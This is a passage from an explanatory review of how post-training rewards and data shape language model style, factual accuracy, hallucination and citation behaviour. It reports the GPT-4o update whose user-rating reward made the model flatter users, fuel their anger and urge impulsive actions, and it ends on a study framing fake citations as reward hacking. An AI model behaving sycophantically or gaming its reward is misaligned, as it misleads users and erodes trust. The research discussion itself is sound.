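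Comparing answers to the same problems gives good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. It is less certain that the habit spread from Nerdy, because another reward that favoured creatures everywhere would also have raised both rates together. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### A feedback signal that changed the tone

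A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with style. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

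OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up case shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$-0.3(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8w - 0.3.$$

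Training discourages flattery while $w$ is below 37.5% and encourages it above that. Two changes that are each too small to raise $w$ past the threshold could do so together. OpenAI has not published the real weights and says only that each change may have contributed.

OpenAI's tests before launch didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings could do well even if its advice had become worse. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy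 and said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Style in the prompt

The style of a prompt can also determine what a model does. For example, formal vocabulary leads Tülu 3 to write unrequested code. Murray and colleagues found that the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and that 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. They also used a tracing method, explained in a later section, to retrieve the 1,000 training examples whose answers most resembled the unwanted code. In 831 of them, the prompt used highly formal language.

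In another case, the format of a question led Tülu 3 to reason less. Its training data includes data-extraction tasks that use set phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and often ask for only a yes or no. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test problems, into that format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving one word instead of working through the problem, and its score fell by 14%.

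The team gave the same questions to Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training. Its answers stayed about the same length and its accuracy hardly changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder. But Qwen2 also has a different base model, so measuring how much the extraction tasks contributed would require retraining Tülu 3 without them.

### Why correcting one feature can feed another

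Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly corrected for one feature at a time, as the length corrections do. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one feature can shift the bias to another, which they call reward bias substitution.

They start with a vector $\Phi$ of measured features, such as length and expressed confidence, and a fixed set of test answers. The reward model's reliance on these features is the vector of coefficients in the best linear fit to its scores $r$:

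$$g = \big(E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1} E[\Phi\, r].$$

To correct for feature $i$, a developer subtracts its part of the score, giving $r' = r - g_i\Phi_i$. On the test answers, reliance on feature $i$ is exactly zero and reliance on every other feature is unchanged, so the correction looks perfect.

Reinforcement learning, though, uses answers that the assistant writes. Suppose the score is just $g^\top\Phi$ and the features of the assistant's answers are jointly normal with covariance matrix $C$. The formula for growth in length from the previous section then becomes

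$$\mu' - \mu = \frac{Cg}{\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average features before and after training. Let feature 1 be length and feature 2 confidence. Removing the length term changes the final average confidence by $-C_{21}g_1/\beta$. If longer answers sound less confident, perhaps because hedges take up words, $C_{21}$ is negative and confidence goes up.

For example, if both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, with $g_1 = 0.3$, $g_2 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training without the correction raises length by 2 standard deviations and confidence by 0.5. With the correction, length falls by 1 standard deviation and confidence rises by 2. The reward for confidence is the same in both cases, but without the correction, the reward for length reduces the gain in confidence because the two features are negatively correlated.

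The covariance depends on the assistant, so the same corrected reward model can work well for one assistant and badly for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this by keeping the test answers, the reward model and the correction fixed and changing only the model that training starts from. Depending on that model, the correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, moves the bias or overcorrects. No score computed on the test answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true reward. Measuring the trained assistants' own answers can distinguish them, but only for the features people choose to measure.

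One experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have shown the damage.

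Runs without the penalty stayed at the original levels of confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that the higher confidence caused the errors. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the pressure to be brief may have hurt the answers in some other way.

The side effects are also hard to guess from correlations alone. In the training experiment, a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although a correlation suggested it might increase it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, and found that the replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

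Correcting several features together also has drawbacks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each Skywork pair affected a reward model's errors, then reweighted the pairs to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong answer had the richer style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct one did. Some of that fall occurred because the model had previously chosen correct answers only for their style. But the model also became much worse at judging answers to safety-related prompts that deserve a reply, and the team traced much of this decline to a small class of training pairs.

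### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies why preference training learns irrelevant features. One reason is that the chosen answers have more of the feature on average. Even if they don't, the feature may vary with how much better the chosen answer is, and so partly indicate quality. Adding more pairs from the same source does not remove either pattern.

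Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways, and to pick the winner at random. If the model scores one answer $m$ points above the other, its expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the lead $m$ is 0. With a lead of 2 points, the loss is 0.13 if the favoured answer wins and 2.13 if it loses, or 1.13 on average. Training therefore shrinks the lead, and since the answers are equally good, it can only do this by reducing the weight on whatever else distinguishes them.

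*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, distance, stars and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The model was then tested with that correlation intact, removed or reversed.

| Ties added to the training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
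|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30%, with small irrelevant differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30%, with large irrelevant differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two versions with ties used the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain the gap between them.

Ties have an advantage over the corrections above because nobody has to name the irrelevant feature. A varied enough set of ties would shrink the weight on every irrelevant feature that differs within some pair. If all those weights reached zero, then by the equation for $\mu' - \mu$ no bias would remain to move to other features, and style would change only as far as it correlates with quality.

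Training on a narrow set of ties can itself cause substitution. Suppose a model gives 1 point for emoji and 0.5 for extra length, and a tie pairs a short answer that has emoji with a long one that has none. The emoji answer scores half a point higher, and training closes the gap by lowering the weight on emoji and raising the weight on length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive which ties reduce a model's total reliance on irrelevant features and confirm in simulations that some ties increase it. They suggest choosing the ties on which the model's scores differ most. In a test with planted emoji, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 68.4% accuracy once the correlation was reversed, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties.

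Someone still has to decide that two answers are equally good. In the discussion of the hotel test, a reader objected that a judge fooled by answers that merely look good will also pick the wrong ties. The team agreed that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement available, though they can reduce its reliance on cruder impressions. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes finding ties automatically by checking whether two answers agree on the facts. That may work for factual questions, but agreement on facts doesn't make two pieces of advice equally useful.

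The hotel and emoji tests also scored choices between given options. They didn't measure whether training on ties makes an assistant's written answers more confident or more flattering, and Lamparth and colleagues would require that evidence.

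## Factual content and what the model already knows

Two answers of the same length and style can differ in factual density, the number of checkable claims per unit of text. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two such claims in nine words, while "She led a remarkable life that continues to inspire" is the same length and contains none.

Density is easy to confuse with accuracy and with novelty. If an answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens and makes $n$ claims, of which $t$ are true and $u_M$ are unknown to model $M$, then

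$$\text{density} = \frac{n}{|y|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{t}{n}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{u_M}{n}.$$

Whether a claim is novel depends on the model, but its truth, the density of factual claims and the presence of citations do not. A true claim can be new to the model, and the model can reliably repeat a false one. Factual density may partly explain why people prefer longer answers. A citation makes a claim easier to check, but does not make it true or familiar to the model.

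In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,467 answers from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, into 64,301 claims, or 18.5 per answer. About 11 of those 18.5 require knowledge the prompt doesn't supply. Suppose the model doesn't know a fifth of such claims, independently of one another. The probability that an answer includes at least one unknown fact is then $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ with three such claims and 91% with eleven. Unknown facts actually cluster in obscure topics, so the probability probably rises more slowly with the number of claims, but removing every answer that contains an unknown fact would still remove most answers with many claims.

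Fine-tuning a model on a true fact can make it hallucinate if it didn't already know the fact. If the base model already connects Curie with Warsaw, fine-tuning only has to teach it to give that fact when asked. If it doesn't, the model can lower its loss only by storing a new fact or by getting better at producing plausible birthplaces. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of prior knowledge by using the same kinds of facts about 3,000 invented people, some familiar to the model and some not. They continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model on biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. When the questions about one of these attributes used people who were not in the biographies, the model's accuracy on that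 attribute for other, familiar people was less than half as high as when all the training questions used familiar people.

### How the effect was found

The controlled finding comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). A hallucination here is a plausible but false answer. The team asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions by the results.

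| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, a sample sometimes | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. But sets with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, so to separate the two effects, the team deleted the unknown facts and trained again on the rest. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, deleting the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown facts did much worse than those trained without them. Stopping early prevents most of the harm because the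 model learns unknown facts slowly and has not yet learned most of them by then.

A linear fit summarises the trend:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\, f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\, f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of the whole training set that consists of facts of that type which the model has learned. In a half-and-half set, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. With only unknown facts in training, accuracy on test facts that the base model had always answered correctly dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same stretch.

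Training only on the most familiar ("highly known") facts isn't ideal either. It gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" facts. All of these results come from one model answering short questions.

### The effect as forgetting

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) interprets these errors as the loss of facts the model used to know. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and kept other highly known facts out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When training included no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy on facts the model had only partly known fell further, from 64% to 43%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters,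 ended 11 to 12 points less accurate than the same models trained only on known facts.

Their main remedy is self-distillation. The model first trains on known facts for one pass, and a frozen copy of it becomes the teacher. The rest of training uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

whose second term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the teacher's. Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, against 95% with ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that restrict changes to the weights, including the popular low-rank method LoRA, did no better than 83% on the held-out facts.

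A developer who wants a model to learn only the format of the training data can update the attention layers and freeze the rest. When the small model was trained this way, it learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% of the held-out ones. However, according to an appendix to the same work, updating the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and only one of its parts may be updated. This contradicts the earlier result, so the method needs to be tested on the model in question.

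Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction data set.

| Training | Preferred on AlpacaEval | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with the base model, far less than in the experiment where half the training data was unknown facts. The team measured AlpacaEval after four passes, where they would have stopped, but factual accuracy at the end of training. A developer who stops early may therefore lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

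### Guessing or interference

An older explanation is that unknown facts teach a model to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that can't work out the answers to a set of unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by giving all of them the same well-chosen guess,

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

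where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. They tested this with multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B. In one training set, answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the trained model drifted towards half B and half C. In another test, labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" taught the model to say so when a question was unfamiliar. The same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random did not.

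Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when they relabelled the half of a training set that was unknown to the model with "I don't know". The model then answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered held at 61.8% to the end of training.

Interference is a different mechanism, in which learning a fact about one subject changes what the model recalls about similar subjects because it stores them in overlapping ways. To distinguish interference from learned guessing and from a lack of capacity, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. If answering unknown questions taught guessing, both kinds of place should do equal harm,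 and if capacity were short, harm should grow with the number of facts for both. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand to a million.

Replacing one or two tokens of each name with pieces of an identifier gave losses between those for full names and identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for full names, 7.2 with one token replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for identifiers. The similarity between the base model's internal representations of these places and of real cities fell in the same order, from 0.71 for full names to 0.45 for identifiers.

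To explain the order, the team treats the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each subject to a vector $u$ for its answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u \rangle \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to the overlap of the two names.

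The predicted forgetting from learning $M$ new facts rises with $M$ times the average squared overlap. This matches the order of the results within each experiment but not across experiments. With the measured similarity of 0.45, the product is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers. It can't exceed 10,000 for ten thousand names, yet the names caused more forgetting. The relevant overlap must be narrower than the similarity the team measured, perhaps what remains after removing features that all the vectors share. Kaplan and colleagues offer the account as qualitative.

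The experiment with invented places is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. It doesn't quite rule out guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about things that look like place names, and it would then guess less as the invented names came to look more like identifiers. The model's internal representations of held-out subjects also shifted by about 11% when it learned name-like places and by 5% when it learned identifiers, which supports interference. The two accounts mostly concern different errors, and a fine-tuned model can make both kinds. Kang and colleagues asked about things the model had never known, while Kaplan and colleagues asked about things it had known before.

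The damage also spreads to other kinds of question. Dang and colleagues found that the spread depends more on wording than on meaning. Training on unknown facts in one task lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, whether or not they asked for the same thing, and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. The models' attention to the person's name in the question also fell. Wording alone can't explain the damage, though, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same relation and the same training for names and identifiers.

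### Fitting the answers to the model

A developer can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the example answers, without changing how the model trains. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on the OpenAssistant data with Qwen3-4B-Base. Their preferred method, Recall Rewrite, writes five questions about each claim and samples two answers per question from the base model. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

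The trained models wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 varied entities (WildHalu), and an automatic checker compared their claims with Wikipedia or web search results.

| Method | Training answers to factual prompts | Claims supported, WildHalu | Claims supported, biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | Human answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
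| FLAME | Base model's own answers | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | Base model's own answers, only claims that Wikipedia supports | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | Human answers without claims the model finds improbable | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | Human answers without claims the model can't recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME shows that a model's own answers are not a safe source, because they include its mistakes. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 on biographies in FActScore, a common factuality measure, against 34.1 for standard fine-tuning, but FActScore counts a refusal as fully correct. Without its 252 refusals, Recall Rewrite averages about 52 on the biographies it did write. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the standard model had invented facts, so they have some value, but the Recall Rewrite model also gave half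 as many correct facts. UNIT-cut is the better choice for a developer who needs full answers.

Recall Rewrite also unintentionally led the trained model to refuse 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, in an instruction-following test.

The comparison between methods changes several properties of the answers together, so the team ran a test meant to vary only the share of known claims. Each training set had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. With 100%, 50% and 0% known claims, the share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, and the model refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Going from 0% to 50% known claims barely raised the supported share, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady slope. The refusals may explain this. If every training answer uses known facts, unfamiliarity predicts a refusal, and the model can learn to refuse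 when a subject is unfamiliar. Answers full of unknown facts teach it to answer anyway. The sets also differed somewhat in claims per answer, from 16.5 down to 12.6.

The effect of unknown facts also depends on how concentrated they are within a type of fact and on the order of the training data, neither of which is captured by their overall share. Dang and colleagues found that even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage when the data contained no known facts of the same type. Using known facts as the last 20% of the training data restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while mixing the same facts in at random helped less.

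### Recording novelty

A label such as "20% new facts" depends on the model and its pretraining as well as the data set, and on the threshold for counting a claim as known. Of the same 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims in OpenAssistant, Becker and colleagues classed 20.6% as unknown to Qwen3-4B-Base and 19.3% as unknown to the base model of OLMo 3 7B, though the unknown claims may differ between the two. The threshold made a larger difference than the model here. The share of claims that counted as known to Qwen ranged from 53.6% to 84.7% as the threshold varied.

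A developer can permanently store the material for measuring novelty: each claim, its place in the answer, its type, the evidence on whether it is true, and a set of questions that test for it. For each base model, the developer also needs to record the exact checkpoint, the prompts and sampling settings, the raw answers, the judgement on each answer, and the thresholds. Anyone with the raw answers can then apply a different threshold without querying the model again. Becker and colleagues released their claims, questions, answers and judgements. They paid about $44 in helper-model fees to process 3,468 examples. Of that, $30 went on extracting claims and writing questions, which could be reused for another base model.

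A record of the training data is incomplete for reinforcement learning, because the model writes some of the text it trains on. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct, rewarded answers. The models' tendency to pick these statements in multiple-choice tests later rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside training. The rise was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement a moment later. The original data set held only questions and correct answers, so a developer tracing such an error would need saved samples of the reasoning and the training step at which each sample was rewarded.

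## Citations

A citation helps a reader check a claim only if its source exists and supports that claim. "Has citations" therefore covers several properties of an answer that can vary separately: whether it cites sources, whether those sources exist, and whether they support its claims.

| Property | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Number | How many citations the answer contains |
| Diversity | How evenly they are spread over different sources |
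| Age | How long ago the sources appeared |
| Position | Which claims carry a citation |
| Agreement | Whether the citations in the text match the reference list |
| Existence | Whether each source is real |
| Support | Whether each source backs its claim |

An answer that cites four papers once each has half as many citations as one that cites a single review eight times, but its sources are far more diverse. All four papers may still be off-topic.

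### Votes by the public

Visitors to Search Arena compare answers from two anonymous models that can search the web. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes there in the spring of 2025 and added citation features to the Bradley-Terry regression. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so a one-unit increase in the normalised difference between the two answers' citation counts was associated with 23% higher odds of winning.

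To see whether voters cared what the sources said, the team had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, though the sample may have included too few of them to detect one.

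The simplest explanation is that many voters never open the links, and an unopened irrelevant link looks as good as a relevant one. But labelling errors could also have narrowed the gap. Whenever the labelling model mislabels a supporting page as irrelevant, or the reverse, each coefficient picks up some of the other's effect. Some "irrelevant" pages were also loosely related to the claim, so voters might reasonably have valued them.

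The kind of source also mattered a little. With the number of citations held fixed, technical sites, community blogs and social media had small positive coefficients (0.057 to 0.073), while Wikipedia had a negative one (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

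### Votes by researchers

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a coefficient of only 0.039 for the number of citations, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones.

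These voters apparently favoured correct attribution, whereas Search Arena's voters rewarded relevant and irrelevant citations about equally. This contrast is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. If the researchers who voted penalised only contradicting citations, the coefficient for the combined category could still be negative.

### Separating number from diversity

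Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked for public data in which two answers to the same question both had citations and people clearly preferred one of them. They found two usable datasets, and annotators in both had access to the cited sources. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons covering 23 models. ResearchQA provided 169, in which PhD-level annotators compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

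They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to each:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid u)}{1-P(y=1 \mid u)} = X\beta + Zu, \qquad u \sim N(0, G).$$

Here $y=1$ means answer A won. $X$ holds the differences between the two answers, and $\beta$ holds their effects across all comparisons (it is unrelated to the penalty strength in reinforcement learning). $Z$ records which groups a comparison belongs to, such as the models that wrote the answers or the subject of the question, and $u$ holds an adjustment for each group. An adjustment can make one model more likely to win, or make citations matter more in one subject than another. The adjustments come from a normal distribution with covariance $G$, which keeps groups with little data close to the average.

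Hou and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the citations,

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Eight citations of one review give 0. Four papers cited equally often give 2, whether the answer cites each of them once or five times. Age was the average of $\ln(2026 - \text{year})$ over the citations, which only SciArena's data allowed. Mismatch, measured only in ResearchQA, was the number of citations missing from the reference list plus the number of listed works that the text never cited.

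The regression also controlled for length in characters and for unique content, meaning the share of one answer's content that had no match in the other according to an automatic similarity measure. Four open models then judged the same pairs in both orders, without access to the sources, and the team controlled for order as well. Of the four, only Skywork was trained as a reward model.

The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed when the difference in a feature rose by one standard deviation. Parentheses mark estimates that could be due to chance.

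| Data and feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: number | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| SciArena: length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| SciArena: unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| ResearchQA: diversity | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | (+4.4) | (+0.3) |
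| ResearchQA: number | −6.5 | (+0.7) | (+1.5) | (−0.7) | (−2.3) |
| ResearchQA: mismatch | −10.1 | (+0.1) | (−2.3) | (+0.4) | (+1.2) |
| ResearchQA: length | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | (+2.0) |
| ResearchQA: unique content | (−0.2) | (+1.1) | (+2.8) | +7.2 | (+0.7) |

In both collections, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. With diversity held fixed, an extra citation often repeats a source the answer already uses, so people may have disliked the repetition rather than the amount of evidence. They also penalised answers whose text and reference list didn't match, which none of the model judges did reliably. The age of the sources had no significant effect on the judgments of people or models.

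The ResearchQA results deserve less weight. There are only 169 comparisons, and the interval for the number of citations barely excludes zero. All of the comparisons are between the same two models, and the formula has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model cites more varied sources and is better for some other reason, the formula attributes part of its advantage to diversity.

### Why the studies disagree

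Using votes from SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one. Controlling for diversity can't explain this difference alone. Even if every extra standard deviation of citations brought a full standard deviation of diversity, the two effects in the table would still add up to a loss of nearly 2 points. Hou and colleagues also controlled for unique content and left out pairs in which either answer had no citations. Answers without citations probably do badly in a literature task, so including them would make citing more look better.

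The gap between SciArena and Search Arena has other possible causes. SciArena's voters are researchers judging questions in their own field, so they are better placed to notice a citation that doesn't fit. SciArena also gives both models the same 30 retrieved passages and removes most formatting, whereas the models in Search Arena do their own searching, so a long list of sources there may indicate a more thorough search. In Search Arena, sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one. The regression includes a term for each model, which controls for such average differences but not for the extra searching a model does on a particular question.

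These results are correlations. Nobody assigned citations to answers at random, so an answer with well-chosen sources may have won because the model that wrote it was also better at answering the question. Measuring a citation's effect on votes would require comparing two versions of the same answer that differ only in that citation.

### Altering the references

Hou and colleagues ran similar experiments, but only on the model judges. They took one answer from each ResearchQA pair and changed only its reference list. In separate tests, they changed the years to future ones, changed them to random wrong past years, shuffled the words within each title, and swapped the links so that titles led to the wrong pages.

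Each of the first three changes lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the links lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, even though a wrong link would stop a reader from checking the claim. For two of the four judges, chance could explain that drop. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future publication date is obviously impossible. Random past years may make the references look outdated, or the judges may have memorised some of the real dates. Judges that can't open the sources respond to how a reference list looks, but it is unclear how much its validity affects their preferences.

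A citation can also make a model less trusting. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim made all seven models tested more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 points. The prestige of the supposed venue made no difference.

### Where a citation is needed

A developer must also decide which claims should have a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for problems such as vague wording or doubtful truth. They sorted the sentences into eight groups, paired sentences from different groups, and asked 402 people which one in each pair should have a citation. Removing broken sentences left 2,596 pairs. People chose medical sentences more often than sentences from any group they were paired with, from 57% of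 the time against jargon to 76% against vague sentences.

Eleven language models chose between the same pairs. The best, DeepSeek, agreed with people 62.7% of the time, and the smallest, Llama 1B, did no better than chance. Only one person judged each pair, so the data don't show how often two people would agree, and 63% may be closer to the highest achievable agreement than it seems.

The models disagreed with people in consistent ways. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for Mistral Small. For sentences with personal names, the rates were 51.7% for people and 41.3% for Llama 70B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to people on both. Nearly all the models chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "Citation needed" more often than people did. Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. Ando and Harada suspect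 that the models learned this from Wikipedia, which is common in training data. They didn't test that, and since the tagged sentences include medical ones, a preference for medical text could explain part of the gap.

They then trained five models on about half of the pairs with DPO. Agreement with people rose by a relative 9% to 12% in three models, which would take Llama 1B from about 50% to 56%. It fell slightly in Llama 70B and Mistral Small. So preference training can change at least some models' judgement of where citations belong. In the test, though, the models picked between two sentences, and a model that picks well may still cite badly in its own answers.

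### What training does to a model's citing

The disagreement between the voting studies matters because training could make a model give more or fewer irrelevant citations, depending on whose votes it uses. As an invented example, suppose an assistant's answers average six supporting citations and three irrelevant ones, and each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for every citation, the formula for growth in length gives an increase of $0.1 \times 1^2/\beta$ in each kind. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is two more of each, and the irrelevant share rises from 33% to 38%. If the reward model still adds 0.1 points for each supporting citation but subtracts 0.1 for each irrelevant one, the assistant ends up with eight supporting and one irrelevant, a share of 11%. The first reward resembles Search Arena's votes, and the second resembles SciArena's.

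No published experiment seems to have varied only the citations in preference pairs or example answers and then measured how the trained model cites. To do this, researchers could make several versions of the same answers, for instance with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none, and train a copy of the same model on each.

The closest evidence is a comparison in *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an open model that searches and writes long reports. The team took a checkpoint from step 650 of reinforcement learning and continued it to step 1300 twice, once with a reward for citations and once without, keeping everything else the same. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, so the reward didn't improve overall performance. These scores don't show whether the two models cited differently, and both started from a checkpoint already trained with the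 citation reward.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tracked how often three open models cited sources as they went through post-training. Each version answered 900 questions on US court cases and on academic and medical literature, under four prompts. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation.

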